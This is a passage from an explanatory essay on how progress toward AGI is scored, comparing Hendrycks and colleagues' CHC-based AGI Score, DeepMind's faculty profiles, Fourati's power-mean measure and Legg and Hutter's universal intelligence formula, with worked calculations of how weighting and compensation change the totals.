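If general intelligence is a list of separate abilities, an unfinished system could be excellent at some and hopeless at others, whereas Goertzel and Wigmore expected an incomplete system to do badly at almost everything. Its progress would be the share of the list it had mastered. Psychologists have spent more than a century compiling such a list for people, and Hendrycks and colleagues used it to calculate their 57% for GPT-5.

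### How factor analysis produced the list

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges human mental abilities on three levels. The lowest level has dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a string of digits or rotating a shape in the mind. The middle level groups these into a smaller number of broad abilities, such as working memory and visual processing. The top level is *g*, Spearman's general factor.

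Psychologists inferred these levels, which can't be observed directly, from correlations between test results. A correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely people's results on one test follow their results on another. Spearman had noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others, so nearly every correlation was positive. Factor analysis is a mathematical method for finding a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain such a pattern.

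Suppose a large group of people takes tests in vocabulary, history, number series and pattern puzzles. Vocabulary and history scores correlate at 0.65, as do number series and pattern puzzle scores, while every other pair correlates at 0.40. A factor's loading on a test is the strength of its link to that test. A factor with the same loading on all four tests produces a correlation between any two of them equal to the loading squared. A loading of about 0.63 therefore explains the correlations of 0.40 but leaves 0.25 of each 0.65 unexplained. Adding one factor for vocabulary and history and another for number series and pattern puzzles, each with a loading of 0.5, explains the rest, because 0.5 squared is 0.25. An analyst might name the three factors general intelligence, knowledge and reasoning.

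Two factors, knowledge and reasoning, that correlate at about 0.62 reproduce exactly the same correlations without a general factor, so the data don't require one.

Psychologists argued over this choice for most of the twentieth century. Spearman thought one general factor, *g*, explained most of how people performed on mental tests, while Louis Thurstone in 1938 proposed seven primary abilities instead. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, which is what they have learned. His student John Horn added further broad abilities, such as visual and auditory processing, and denied that *g* was a real ability. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 datasets from earlier studies and in 1993 published the three-level hierarchy with *g* at the top. Kevin McGrew, who later became one of Hendrycks's co-authors, combined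 Carroll's scheme with Cattell and Horn's in the late 1990s.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's test scores. This factor need not reflect a single underlying ability. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that scores would correlate even without one if each test drew on a large sample of small, unrelated mental processes. For example, if every test uses a random half of a thousand such processes, any two tests share about half of the processes they use, and their scores correlate at about 0.5.

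Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow CHC to some extent. Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom have objected that *g* accounts for most of what these tests measure reliably, so separate scores for the broad abilities add little. If they are right, the list is least informative about humans, whose test scores it was based on.

### From the list to the AGI Score

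Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability's 10 points among narrower tasks. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. A system earns the deduction points if it matches the human level of 86% on a set of logic questions. It earns the adaptation point if it makes fewer than 15 errors while sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning.

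The tests of long-term memory storage are strict. An examiner might give the system a new 3,000-word story, let it take in another 48 hours' worth of material, and then ask about the story in a fresh session with external tools switched off. In another task, the system must still remember after a week that the user likes the Oxford comma.

The table gives the full ability profiles of the two models that Hendrycks and colleagues scored.

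| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half of culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None lost |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None lost |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction, all of adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All of sound, most of vision, half of combining senses |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
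| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Avoiding false answers, a third of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, half of perception, a third of image generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgement, a third of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

The first version of the paper put GPT-5 at 58% because its summary listed 5 points for working memory. The paper's breakdown added up to 4 points, with 2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for vision and 1 for combining senses. Hendrycks and colleagues give the corrected total of 57% on the project's website.

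Two examiners could easily differ by more than that one point. The score is based on task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade systems and reach their own estimates. Some tasks have exact pass marks, but others, such as making a diagram of photosynthesis, leave room for judgement.

At least 12 points of GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4 come from handling pictures and sound, which the scored version of GPT-4 could not do at all, so the lead is weaker evidence of better reasoning than it might seem.

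### Progress since GPT-5

The two profiles are now out of date. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a total for a 2026 model. Results on related tests give some idea of which gaps have narrowed.

On-the-spot reasoning has clearly improved. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the ARC-AGI tests as related to their induction and adaptation tasks. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 84.6% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 required it to infer unstated rules from feedback, which is close to the skill the adaptation point measures. Full marks for reasoning would add 3 points to GPT-5's total.

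Vision needed more improvement. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, a model from fifteen months earlier. On part of a spatial-reasoning test, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, up from GPT-4o's 43.8%. The pass mark was 80%, and the human average was 88.9%. On MindCube, a test of keeping track of locations, GPT-5 scored 59.7%, up from 38.8%, but the pass mark was 90%. Even the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible.

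Later models are better at keeping track of what they see, but still not reliable. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) had models search a picture of boxes for hidden tokens without opening any box needlessly. Gemini 3 Pro, which came out three months after GPT-5, played perfectly with eight boxes. With twelve boxes and two kinds of token, it averaged 0.79 out of 1, and its results varied widely between runs.

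False answers have been a more persistent problem. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, and passing requires a rate below 5%. Anthropic's models already gave them much less often, so Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to solve the problem. But in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still tended to give wrong answers confidently.

It is unclear whether long-term memory storage would still score zero. Many products now store notes about a user between sessions, and good enough notes could let a product answer questions about last week's story. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not give it full credit, because they regard searchable stores and very long inputs as "capability contortions" that hide the lack of a real memory. They suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's internal numbers as it gains experience.

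Adam Khoja, who worked on both the score and the essay, thought continual learning was the only gap that needed a breakthrough. He gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When a newsletter republished the essay, which he wrote with Hiscott, he added that newer models had made him more confident.

### Assumptions behind the total

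*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the score's ten abilities are fixed in advance, so a system can't pass by excelling at a favourable few. This is a clear advantage over lists that people draw up with a particular system in mind. The same paper separates the origin of CHC from later decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines and weight them. A century of research on people supports the list of abilities much better than it supports those decisions.

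Even the list may be incomplete for machines. Factor analysis works on differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree. No healthy adult scores higher than another on an intelligence test for knowing that a cup still exists when it is behind a box, or for remembering what job they have, but a machine could lack either ability. Current versions of CHC also contain more than fifteen broad abilities, including touch and smell, so choosing ten required deciding which ones matter for AGI.

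Adding up the scores works best if the abilities are separable, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe them as deeply interdependent. Understanding a film, for example, takes vision, hearing and working memory. One weakness can lower the score under several headings. A system that knows no calculus loses 2 points, but one that can't handle images loses at least 18. It loses all 10 points for visual processing, 4 for visual working memory, 2 for working memory that combines senses and 2 for induction from pictures, as well as any points for picture tasks under other headings.

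The weights matter even more. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the percentage a system scores on ability *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that ability's weight, the total is

*T* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>10</sub>*s*<sub>10</sub>

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose someone thinks that knowledge, literacy and mathematics deserve 20% each, with the other seven abilities sharing the remaining 40%. GPT-5 then gets 0.2 × (90 + 100 + 100) = 58 points from those three. Its scores on the other seven add up to 280, and 280 × 0.4/7 = 16, so the total is 74%. The table shows what happens under this and two other schemes.

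| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for each ability | 27% | 57% |
| 20% each for knowledge, literacy and mathematics | 41% | 74% |
| 30% for long-term memory storage, the other nine equal | 21% | 44% |
| The three memory abilities merged into one, all eight equal | 29% | 65% |

The last row poses the biggest problem for the score because it also uses equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues follow CHC in treating working memory, long-term storage and retrieval as three abilities, so memory gets 30% of the total. Counting memory as one ability and weighting every ability equally would raise GPT-5's score by eight points. Equal weighting therefore doesn't determine a score until people agree on how to divide intelligence into abilities.

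The right weights depend on what the total is for. If it is meant to predict how useful a system will be, the weights should reflect how much each ability contributes to useful work, which would differ between a translator and an air traffic controller. If it is meant to show how much of the development is finished, the weights should reflect how hard each ability is to build, and long-term memory storage would probably get much more than 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and they say other schemes could be reasonable.

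Points within an ability also represent unequal amounts of progress. For the induction task, the examiner ranks the system against people on Raven's matrices, which are grids of patterns with one piece missing. On each version of the test, a system earns no points below the 50th percentile, 1 point from the 50th up to the 90th, and 2 points at the 90th or above. Rising from the 49th percentile to the 50th therefore earns as much as rising from the 50th to the 90th. In visual perception, mastering one of five tasks earns 2 points, mastering three more earns nothing, and mastering the fifth earns the other 2.

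The score is also capped. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so its successors can't raise that part of the score, even by doing research that no well-educated adult could follow.

### Human tests taken by machines

The main objection to this approach, which also underlies Goertzel's remark about verbal analogies, is that a test predicts a person's other abilities because human abilities correlate, and a machine's may not. For example, people who are good at repeating digits backwards also tend to be better at following complicated instructions. A language model can repeat digits backwards because the digits are still in its input, and research on people can't show whether doing so predicts its other abilities.

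Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this. They write that tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict people's results on other mental tests but may not do so for AI. This is one reason they give for weighting all ten abilities equally. Equal weighting stops an examiner from using reasoning to predict the other nine abilities, but the examiner still has to use a few tasks to represent many within each ability.

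The objection would be weaker if models' scores correlated as people's do. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined this in 2024 with 591 language models and 12 tests. According to Krakauer's summary, all the scores reflected a strong general factor. But Ilić and Gignac called it artificial general *achievement*, because it resembled learned knowledge and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence. More recent studies also found a general factor.

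| Sample | Tests | Share of variation due to the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| People, typical studies | various | 40–60% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| The same 19 models, after allowing for release date | 5 | 77% |

In 2023, however, Ryan Burnell, who later led DeepMind's framework, and three other researchers analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one dominant factor: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

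The general factor appears stronger in models than in people, possibly because the samples mix small, old models with large, new ones. Among children aged four to sixteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. Size could similarly raise a language model's scores on many tests together. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, found that the dominant factor in a large set of scores seemed to be a stand-in for model size. A statistical model that accounted for size separately no longer needed that factor, and it predicted scores on unseen tests better than an existing method that uses models' scores on other tests. Krakauer's adjustment for release date is a rougher correction of the same kind, and it still leaves a strong general factor.

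Even if the factor is real, it would not show that human tests work on machines, because correlations don't measure how high the scores are. If three models score 70, 80 and 90 on history and 10, 15 and 20 on reading clocks, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model with the best history score misreads four clocks out of five.

The studies also cover only a small part of the list. Krakauer's five tests are text questions on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, and none of them covers hearing, speed or long-term memory. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage, which suggests that the correlations would be much weaker across all ten abilities. Such a gap is so unusual in people that Henry Molaison, who had one after an operation, became one of the most studied patients in the history of psychology.

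Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four of the tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onward, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend.

He also sees evidence of specialisation in the correlations that remain after he removes the general factor. Most are negative, with an average of −0.24. But when five tests have nearly equal loadings, as these do, removing the factor pushes the average to around −0.25 whatever the models are like. The exceptions are more informative, because competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding at 0.53, which suggests two narrower groups of abilities.

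Haznitrama and colleagues tested more directly whether human tests measure the same thing in machines as in people. They gave ten models three tests that clinicians use on patients: pattern puzzles like Raven's, a search for tokens in boxes, and card sorting. Small groups of volunteers took versions of the same tests.

People and models had trouble with different parts of the box search. Eleven volunteers averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember which boxes they had opened and 0.98 when they could see a record, so most of their mistakes came from forgetting. The models always had the record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard picture version. In one condition, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of what the picture already showed. For these models, the task largely tested the ability to read pictures and use the information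 in them, rather than memory.

The pattern puzzles showed a similar reversal. People solved 81% of the picture puzzles in an earlier study, but nine volunteers solved only about 44% of the puzzles made of letters and symbols. The models did better with symbols. The two sets contained different puzzles, so the comparison is rough, but a model's percentile among humans would depend on which set the examiner used. The answer format also affected scores. When the models had to write their own answers to the symbol puzzles instead of choosing from eight options, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 56% to 39%, while GPT-5's rose from 54% to 61%.

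The claim that human tests can't work on machines at all has weaker support. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that eight models all got full marks on a 50-item knowledge test, and puts the probability of this at about 10<sup>−120</sup>, assuming the models answered by tossing coins. Much more likely, they knew the answers and the test was too easy for them. The paper also presents a "theorem" that the general factor in language models has nothing in common with human *g*, but this restates the paper's position without proving it.

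### DeepMind's profile without a total

The idea of scoring AGI against a list of abilities predates the 57% figure. The 2012 roadmap by Adams and colleagues listed 14 areas of competence, including motivation, emotion and building things, which have no headings in the AGI Score. The roadmap was not based on CHC and had no weights or pass marks.

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published at Google DeepMind in March 2026 also has ten headings, which it calls faculties. Eight are building blocks:

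- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and switching between ideas

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, depend on combining these.

This list differs enough from the AGI Score to change a system's apparent strengths. It groups memory under one heading, which the AGI Score splits into three. It doesn't count speed as a faculty, because speed depends partly on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues want examiners to record it for every task. Generation includes control of a robot's body, so a coffee robot would get credit for pouring steadily.

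Their protocol has three stages. Examiners first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks must be private, to prevent contamination, and vary in difficulty and format. An independent party must check the tasks and the results. Examiners then give the same tasks, with the same instructions, to a representative sample of adults. Finally, they plot where the system falls within the human range on each faculty, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.

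Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the ten results as a profile, without weighting them or combining them into a percentage of the way to AGI, which avoids most of the assumptions about weighting. Hendrycks and colleagues do calculate a total, but they recommend publishing the profile alongside it because a high total could hide a failure as serious as amnesia. A profile can show that a system is not at the human level, since one clear weakness is enough, but it can't show whether a system with two weaknesses is closer to that level than a system with three.

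The profile also depends on having good tests for every faculty, but in March 2026 Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The only profiles in their paper are of three hypothetical systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools for the memory tests, but Burnell and colleagues would generally test the whole product, including any built-in tools. They admit that this can spoil a test, since a system that looks up historical events on the internet does not show that it remembers them. At the very least, they say, the human volunteers should have the same tools. If a system can consult stored notes, for example, the volunteers would have to be allowed a notebook.

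## Whether strengths offset weaknesses

Anyone who turns an ability profile into a single percentage has to decide whether a strong ability can make up for a weak one. This is called compensation, and an average allows it without limit. In Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score, one more point for mathematics adds as much to the total as one more point for memory, whatever the system's other scores are. A system can therefore lack an ability entirely and make up the lost points with higher scores on other abilities.

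This is why Hendrycks and colleagues want the profile published alongside the total. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". They also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its overall performance. That comparison is hard to reconcile with their use of an average, which could still give 90% to an engine that couldn't run because it had no fuel pump.

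Whether strengths offset weaknesses matters only for systems that have not reached AGI. Each of the ten abilities can earn at most 10 points, so a system reaches 100% only with full marks on all of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accordingly interprets the standard as parity across the whole profile. Two people can therefore agree on what AGI is and still disagree about how far an unfinished system has come.

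### The power mean

In October 2025 Fares Fourati of KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, proposed a stricter total in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential ability, and that an average rewards specialists. He replaces it with the power mean,

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = [(*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + *s*<sub>2</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / 10]<sup>1/*p*</sup>

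where each *s* is the score on one ability and *p* sets how much compensation is allowed. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, the weak abilities count for more. The formula breaks down at *p* = 0, but the value it approaches there is the geometric mean, which for ten abilities is the tenth root of their product.

The table gives overall scores for an invented system that has only two abilities and scores 90 on one and 10 on the other. A system that scored 50 on both would get 50 in every row.

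| *p* | Name | Total for 90 and 10 | How the abilities depend on one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | They don't; each contributes separately |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30 | Each multiplies the effect of the others |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 | They work in turn, and the slowest takes most of the time |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | 10 | The weakest one sets the limit |

The first row suits a collection of jobs that each need a single ability. If half of an office's work is translation and half is drawing, a system that can only translate does half the work. The second suits a task on which every ability has to succeed, as in the ten-component model of cognitive synergy. The third works like the average speed of a car that covers half a journey at 90 miles an hour and the other half at 10. The average is 18, because the car spends nine-tenths of the time on the slow half.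 In the last row, the abilities form a chain, so only improving the weakest link helps.

Real tasks belong in different rows. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each extreme. Someone who forgets what they meant to do can make up for it by planning carefully, but excellent spatial reasoning won't let a person drive a car if they have never learned the movements. So the right *p* for a general intelligence would depend on which tasks it has to do, and people who disagree about those tasks will disagree about *p* even if they agree on every ability score.

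Fourati avoids choosing a single value by averaging the results for every *p* from −1 to 1. He used GPT-5's scores from before its average was corrected to 57%. GPT-5 gets 58% at *p* = 1, 50% at *p* = 0.5, 16% at *p* = 0 and almost nothing at −0.5 or −1. Its overall score is 24%, while GPT-4's is 7%. The stricter measure puts both models further from AGI but makes progress between them look faster, because GPT-5's ordinary average is about twice GPT-4's, while its overall score is more than three times as high.

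Averaging over a range of *p* values avoids choosing a single *p*, but requires choosing where the range begins and ends. GPT-5 scores almost zero over most of the negative half of Fourati's range, so its overall average of 24% is little more than half its average over the positive half. His formula would give about 46% for a range from 0 to 1, and about 12% for a range from −3 to 1. He chose −1 as the lower limit because lower values penalize uneven profiles so heavily that most improvements no longer noticeably change the score. That is a sensible way to keep the scale usable, but it isn't evidence about how abilities depend on one another.

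### The number that stands in for zero

As fractions, GPT-5's ten scores in the first version were 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The zero is for long-term memory storage. It makes the product of the scores zero, so the geometric mean is also zero, however high the other nine scores are.

Fourati prevents this by replacing any zero with 0.000001. The other nine scores multiply to 0.009072, so the product of all ten becomes 0.000000009072, and its tenth root is 0.157, or about 16%. The result is 16% only if the scores are fractions. The paper's formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and on that scale the same replacement would give 10%.

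The next table varies only the score for memory storage. The second row reproduces Fourati's results, and the others are independent calculations with his formula.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Average over *p* from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 58% | 0% | 22% |
| 0.000001 | 58% | 16% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 58% | 39% | 36% |
| 0.30 | 61% | 55% | 55% |

Fourati describes the small number as the least competence that a test could detect. By that standard, 0.000001 is far too small. A system with a 1% chance of answering each question correctly would get every question wrong on 37% of hundred-question tests, so 0.01 is already hard to distinguish from zero on an ordinary test. Using 0.01 instead is at least as reasonable, and it raises the geometric mean from 16% to 39%.

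GPT-5's zero may also partly reflect the marking scheme. The model earned no points on the memory tasks, but a system that narrowly missed every pass mark could get the same score. An ordinary progress fraction can tolerate a conventional zero like this one, but the geometric mean depends on the ratios between scores, so it needs a true zero, meaning a complete lack of the ability.

The last row of the table is based on Fourati's hypothetical GPT-6, in which memory storage rises to 30% and nothing else changes. The average rises by three points and his overall score more than doubles. He takes this as a sign that modest improvements in the weakest ability can bring disproportionate gains, as anyone who believes in bottlenecks would expect. But the overall score also gains 12 points between the second row and the third, where memory improves from 0.0001% to 1%. A system that remembered 1%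 of what it should would be about as forgetful as before, so the formula itself produces much of that gain.

The system in the amnesia warning is a good test of both measures. It gets full marks for nine abilities and zero for memory storage, so it averages 90%, but Fourati's method gives it 38%, slightly less than a system that scored 40% on everything. The nearest human equivalent is Henry Molaison, whose need for lifelong care makes 90% look too generous. Yet he could hold a conversation and solve crosswords, so ranking him below someone with less than half the normal level of every ability, including language and reasoning, seems too harsh.

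Dividing the abilities more finely makes the strict measure even stricter. In an appendix, Fourati applies the geometric mean to the narrower tasks within each ability. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19%, because it scored zero on adaptation, and its hearing score falls from 60% to about 1%. He concludes that even 24% is optimistic. Combining all ten reduced scores in the same way gives a total of about 1%. People would also score badly. Musical judgement makes up a tenth of the hearing score, so an adult with perfect hearing but no musical judgement would get 25% for hearing instead of 90%.

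### Evidence for the lower figure

Fourati supports the 24% by comparing it with outside tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 7% on his measure. He argues that his measure therefore captures general competence better than the average does.

Two such matches are weak evidence, because there are so many tests to choose from. The paper lists 17 benchmark results for GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, and they range from 1% to 94%, so almost any estimate of progress would be close to one of them. ARC-AGI-2 is also a strange check on Fourati's estimate, which is low mainly because GPT-5 has no long-term memory storage, and the puzzles don't test that.

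The match didn't last, either. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 within months, and Gemini Deep Think later scored far higher. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) notes that scores on the test have sometimes nearly doubled from one model to the next. Fourati's measure can't rise with them, because a system with no memory storage never gets more than 38%, even if it is perfect at everything else. The successor test, ARC-AGI-3, would be no steadier as a reference point. *Tycho* (2026) reports that the best score on that test under standard conditions rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 81.2% by November. The closeness of the two numbers in autumn 2025 therefore does very little to validate Fourati's measure.

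Fourati also appeals to psychology, where he takes the correlations between people's abilities to mean that the abilities reinforce one another. AI test scores correlate too, at 0.82 on average across the eight benchmarks Krakauer compared. But two things can correlate without either depending on the other, as children's foot size and vocabulary do. To show that reasoning depends on memory, researchers would have to change a system's memory and see whether its reasoning changed.

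Another weakness of strict totals is that they penalize a low score equally whether the model lacks an ability or the test is very hard. On the 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 beats Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 58% to 57% on a simple average but loses by 40% to 42% on a geometric mean. Much of the reversal comes from one test of finding things on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Both models also lose heavily for scoring under 2% on a set of contest problems chosen to be extremely hard.

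Gemini 3 Pro scores 67% on these benchmarks by Fourati's method, but he warns against treating such a figure as progress toward AGI when the tests omit essential abilities. He also writes that a system with a bottleneck in any essential ability "cannot be described as achieving a given fraction of AGI". By that standard, GPT-5's 24% is better understood as a combined measure of how high and how even the model's abilities are, not as a fraction of progress toward AGI.

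Evidence about *p* is scarce. Prunty and colleagues use *p* = 0 to rate six AI models for 18 kinds of office and manual work, but they call this value an assumption for making decisions, not something they measured. A related setting in their statistical model controls how far a weak ability holds back a system's answers to test questions. They chose its value because it worked well on simulated systems whose abilities they knew, and they left the question of whether real tasks behave the same way to future research.

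When they varied *p*, nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise rankings of the models stayed the same on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained the best choice for 17 of the 18 kinds of work. This suggests that how far strengths can offset weaknesses matters less to a company deciding which model to try first than to someone who wants to know what percentage of the way to AGI a model has come.

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that whether strengths may offset weaknesses depends on how the total will be used. Offsetting may be harmless in an index that only describes test results. But a law firm that wants to use an AI system for two kinds of legal research can't let success at one offset failure at the other, and a high arithmetic score doesn't make up for citing a case that can't be found. On this view, the firm should set a minimum for each essential ability before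 it looks at any average. The same approach would suit AGI if people could agree on the minimums.

### Do workarounds count as abilities?

An AI system can also use a strong ability to make up for a missing one. A model that can't store new memories may reread a long record of what has happened so far, and one that recalls facts unreliably may look them up. The examiner then has to decide whether the system has the ability or only hides its absence.

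Hendrycks and colleagues think that these workarounds create an illusion of generality. They argue that rereading is slow and takes a lot of computation, and that a very long record can overload the model's attention, so the method fails on jobs that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. Searching for facts hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no private memory that it updates as it works. Their argument relies on the theory that intelligence consists of underlying abilities, which matter because each supports many tasks. A workaround may pass the memory test without supporting the other tasks that depend on memory.

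Burnell and colleagues focus on what a system can accomplish, however it does so. They define memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, and deliberately leave the mechanism open. They also see practical reasons to test the whole product. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and testing the model alone wouldn't show how the product performs. They point out that the human brain has specialised modules too. They concede that their approach oddly makes a model seem to become more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

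*The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, makes an earlier version of this argument using the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, where someone else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts what he has written in it. By these criteria, notes that an AI system keeps permanently and consults without prompting would count as memory, but a file that a user has to find and paste in would not.

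Like Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 inside a harness. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that it averaged 13.3% on the 25 public games by itself and 85.1% with a harness, although the two runs had different budgets. In 22 of the games, the agents saved working code that modelled how the game behaved. In one of these, an agent checked a stored plan of 42 moves by replaying twenty recorded frames through that code. Burnell and colleagues would credit the combined system with the higher score, while Hendrycks and colleagues would treat the gap as a reason to look for what the model lacks.

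The rule for compensation determines how much this disagreement affects a progress fraction. Full credit for stored notes would add only 10 points to GPT-5's average, but on Fourati's measure, 30% credit raises the total from 24% to 55%. Anyone who uses his measure therefore has to settle first whether such workarounds count, or the total will mostly depend on how an examiner chooses to credit the notes.

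Part of the question can be tested. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that workarounds will fail as experience accumulates. An examiner could give a system and human volunteers the same unfamiliar job for several weeks and let both keep notes. If the system fell further behind as its notes grew, the prediction would be right. If it kept pace, including on skills that are hard to put into words, it would be hard to say why the missing ability was still needed. A system that relies on notes might have the opposite of Molaison's problem and fail to improve despite a perfect record of every practice session.

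## Intelligence as a single growing quantity

If every score depended on one underlying quantity, any sensible total would rank systems in the same order. It would then matter much less how the scores are weighted or whether high scores can compensate for low ones. Spearman proposed such a quantity for people. The corresponding theory for machines is that general ability grows along one dimension as developers give a general learning method more data and computing power. Under this theory, an unfinished system's progress is its position on the growth curve.

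The growth of language models since GPT-2 supports this theory, as do the strong correlations among models' test scores. Its supporters still have to say what the quantity is, and their candidates range from a formula covering every possible environment to the length of the software tasks a system can complete.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the theory its most general form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After surveying some 70 informal definitions, they took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts and receives rewards, and an environment is whatever it acts in, such as a maze or a stock market. Their formula is

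Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could produce. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter explain in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments.

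An agent that never earns a reward scores zero. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which would need unlimited computing power, scores highest. Humans are somewhere in between, but nobody knows where, so the measure can't be used to calculate what share of the distance to human level a system has covered.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, either, because no general method finds the shortest program for an environment. A search may find a short program while a shorter candidate is still running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell in every case whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure, possibly Leonid Levin's, which also accounts for a program's running time.

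The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. That difference hardly matters for a file of a million bits, but the formula puts the length in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

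Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a market. One language describes the maze in 1 bit and the market in 3, which gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/8. An agent that scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the market totals 0.46, and an agent that scores 0.3 and 0.8 totals 0.25. In a language that swaps the two lengths, the first agent totals 0.16 and the second 0.44. Bill Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the right choice of language can make almost the entire score depend on any one environment. To address this, Legg and Hutter suggested choosing the language by a rule, such as taking the simplest possible machine.

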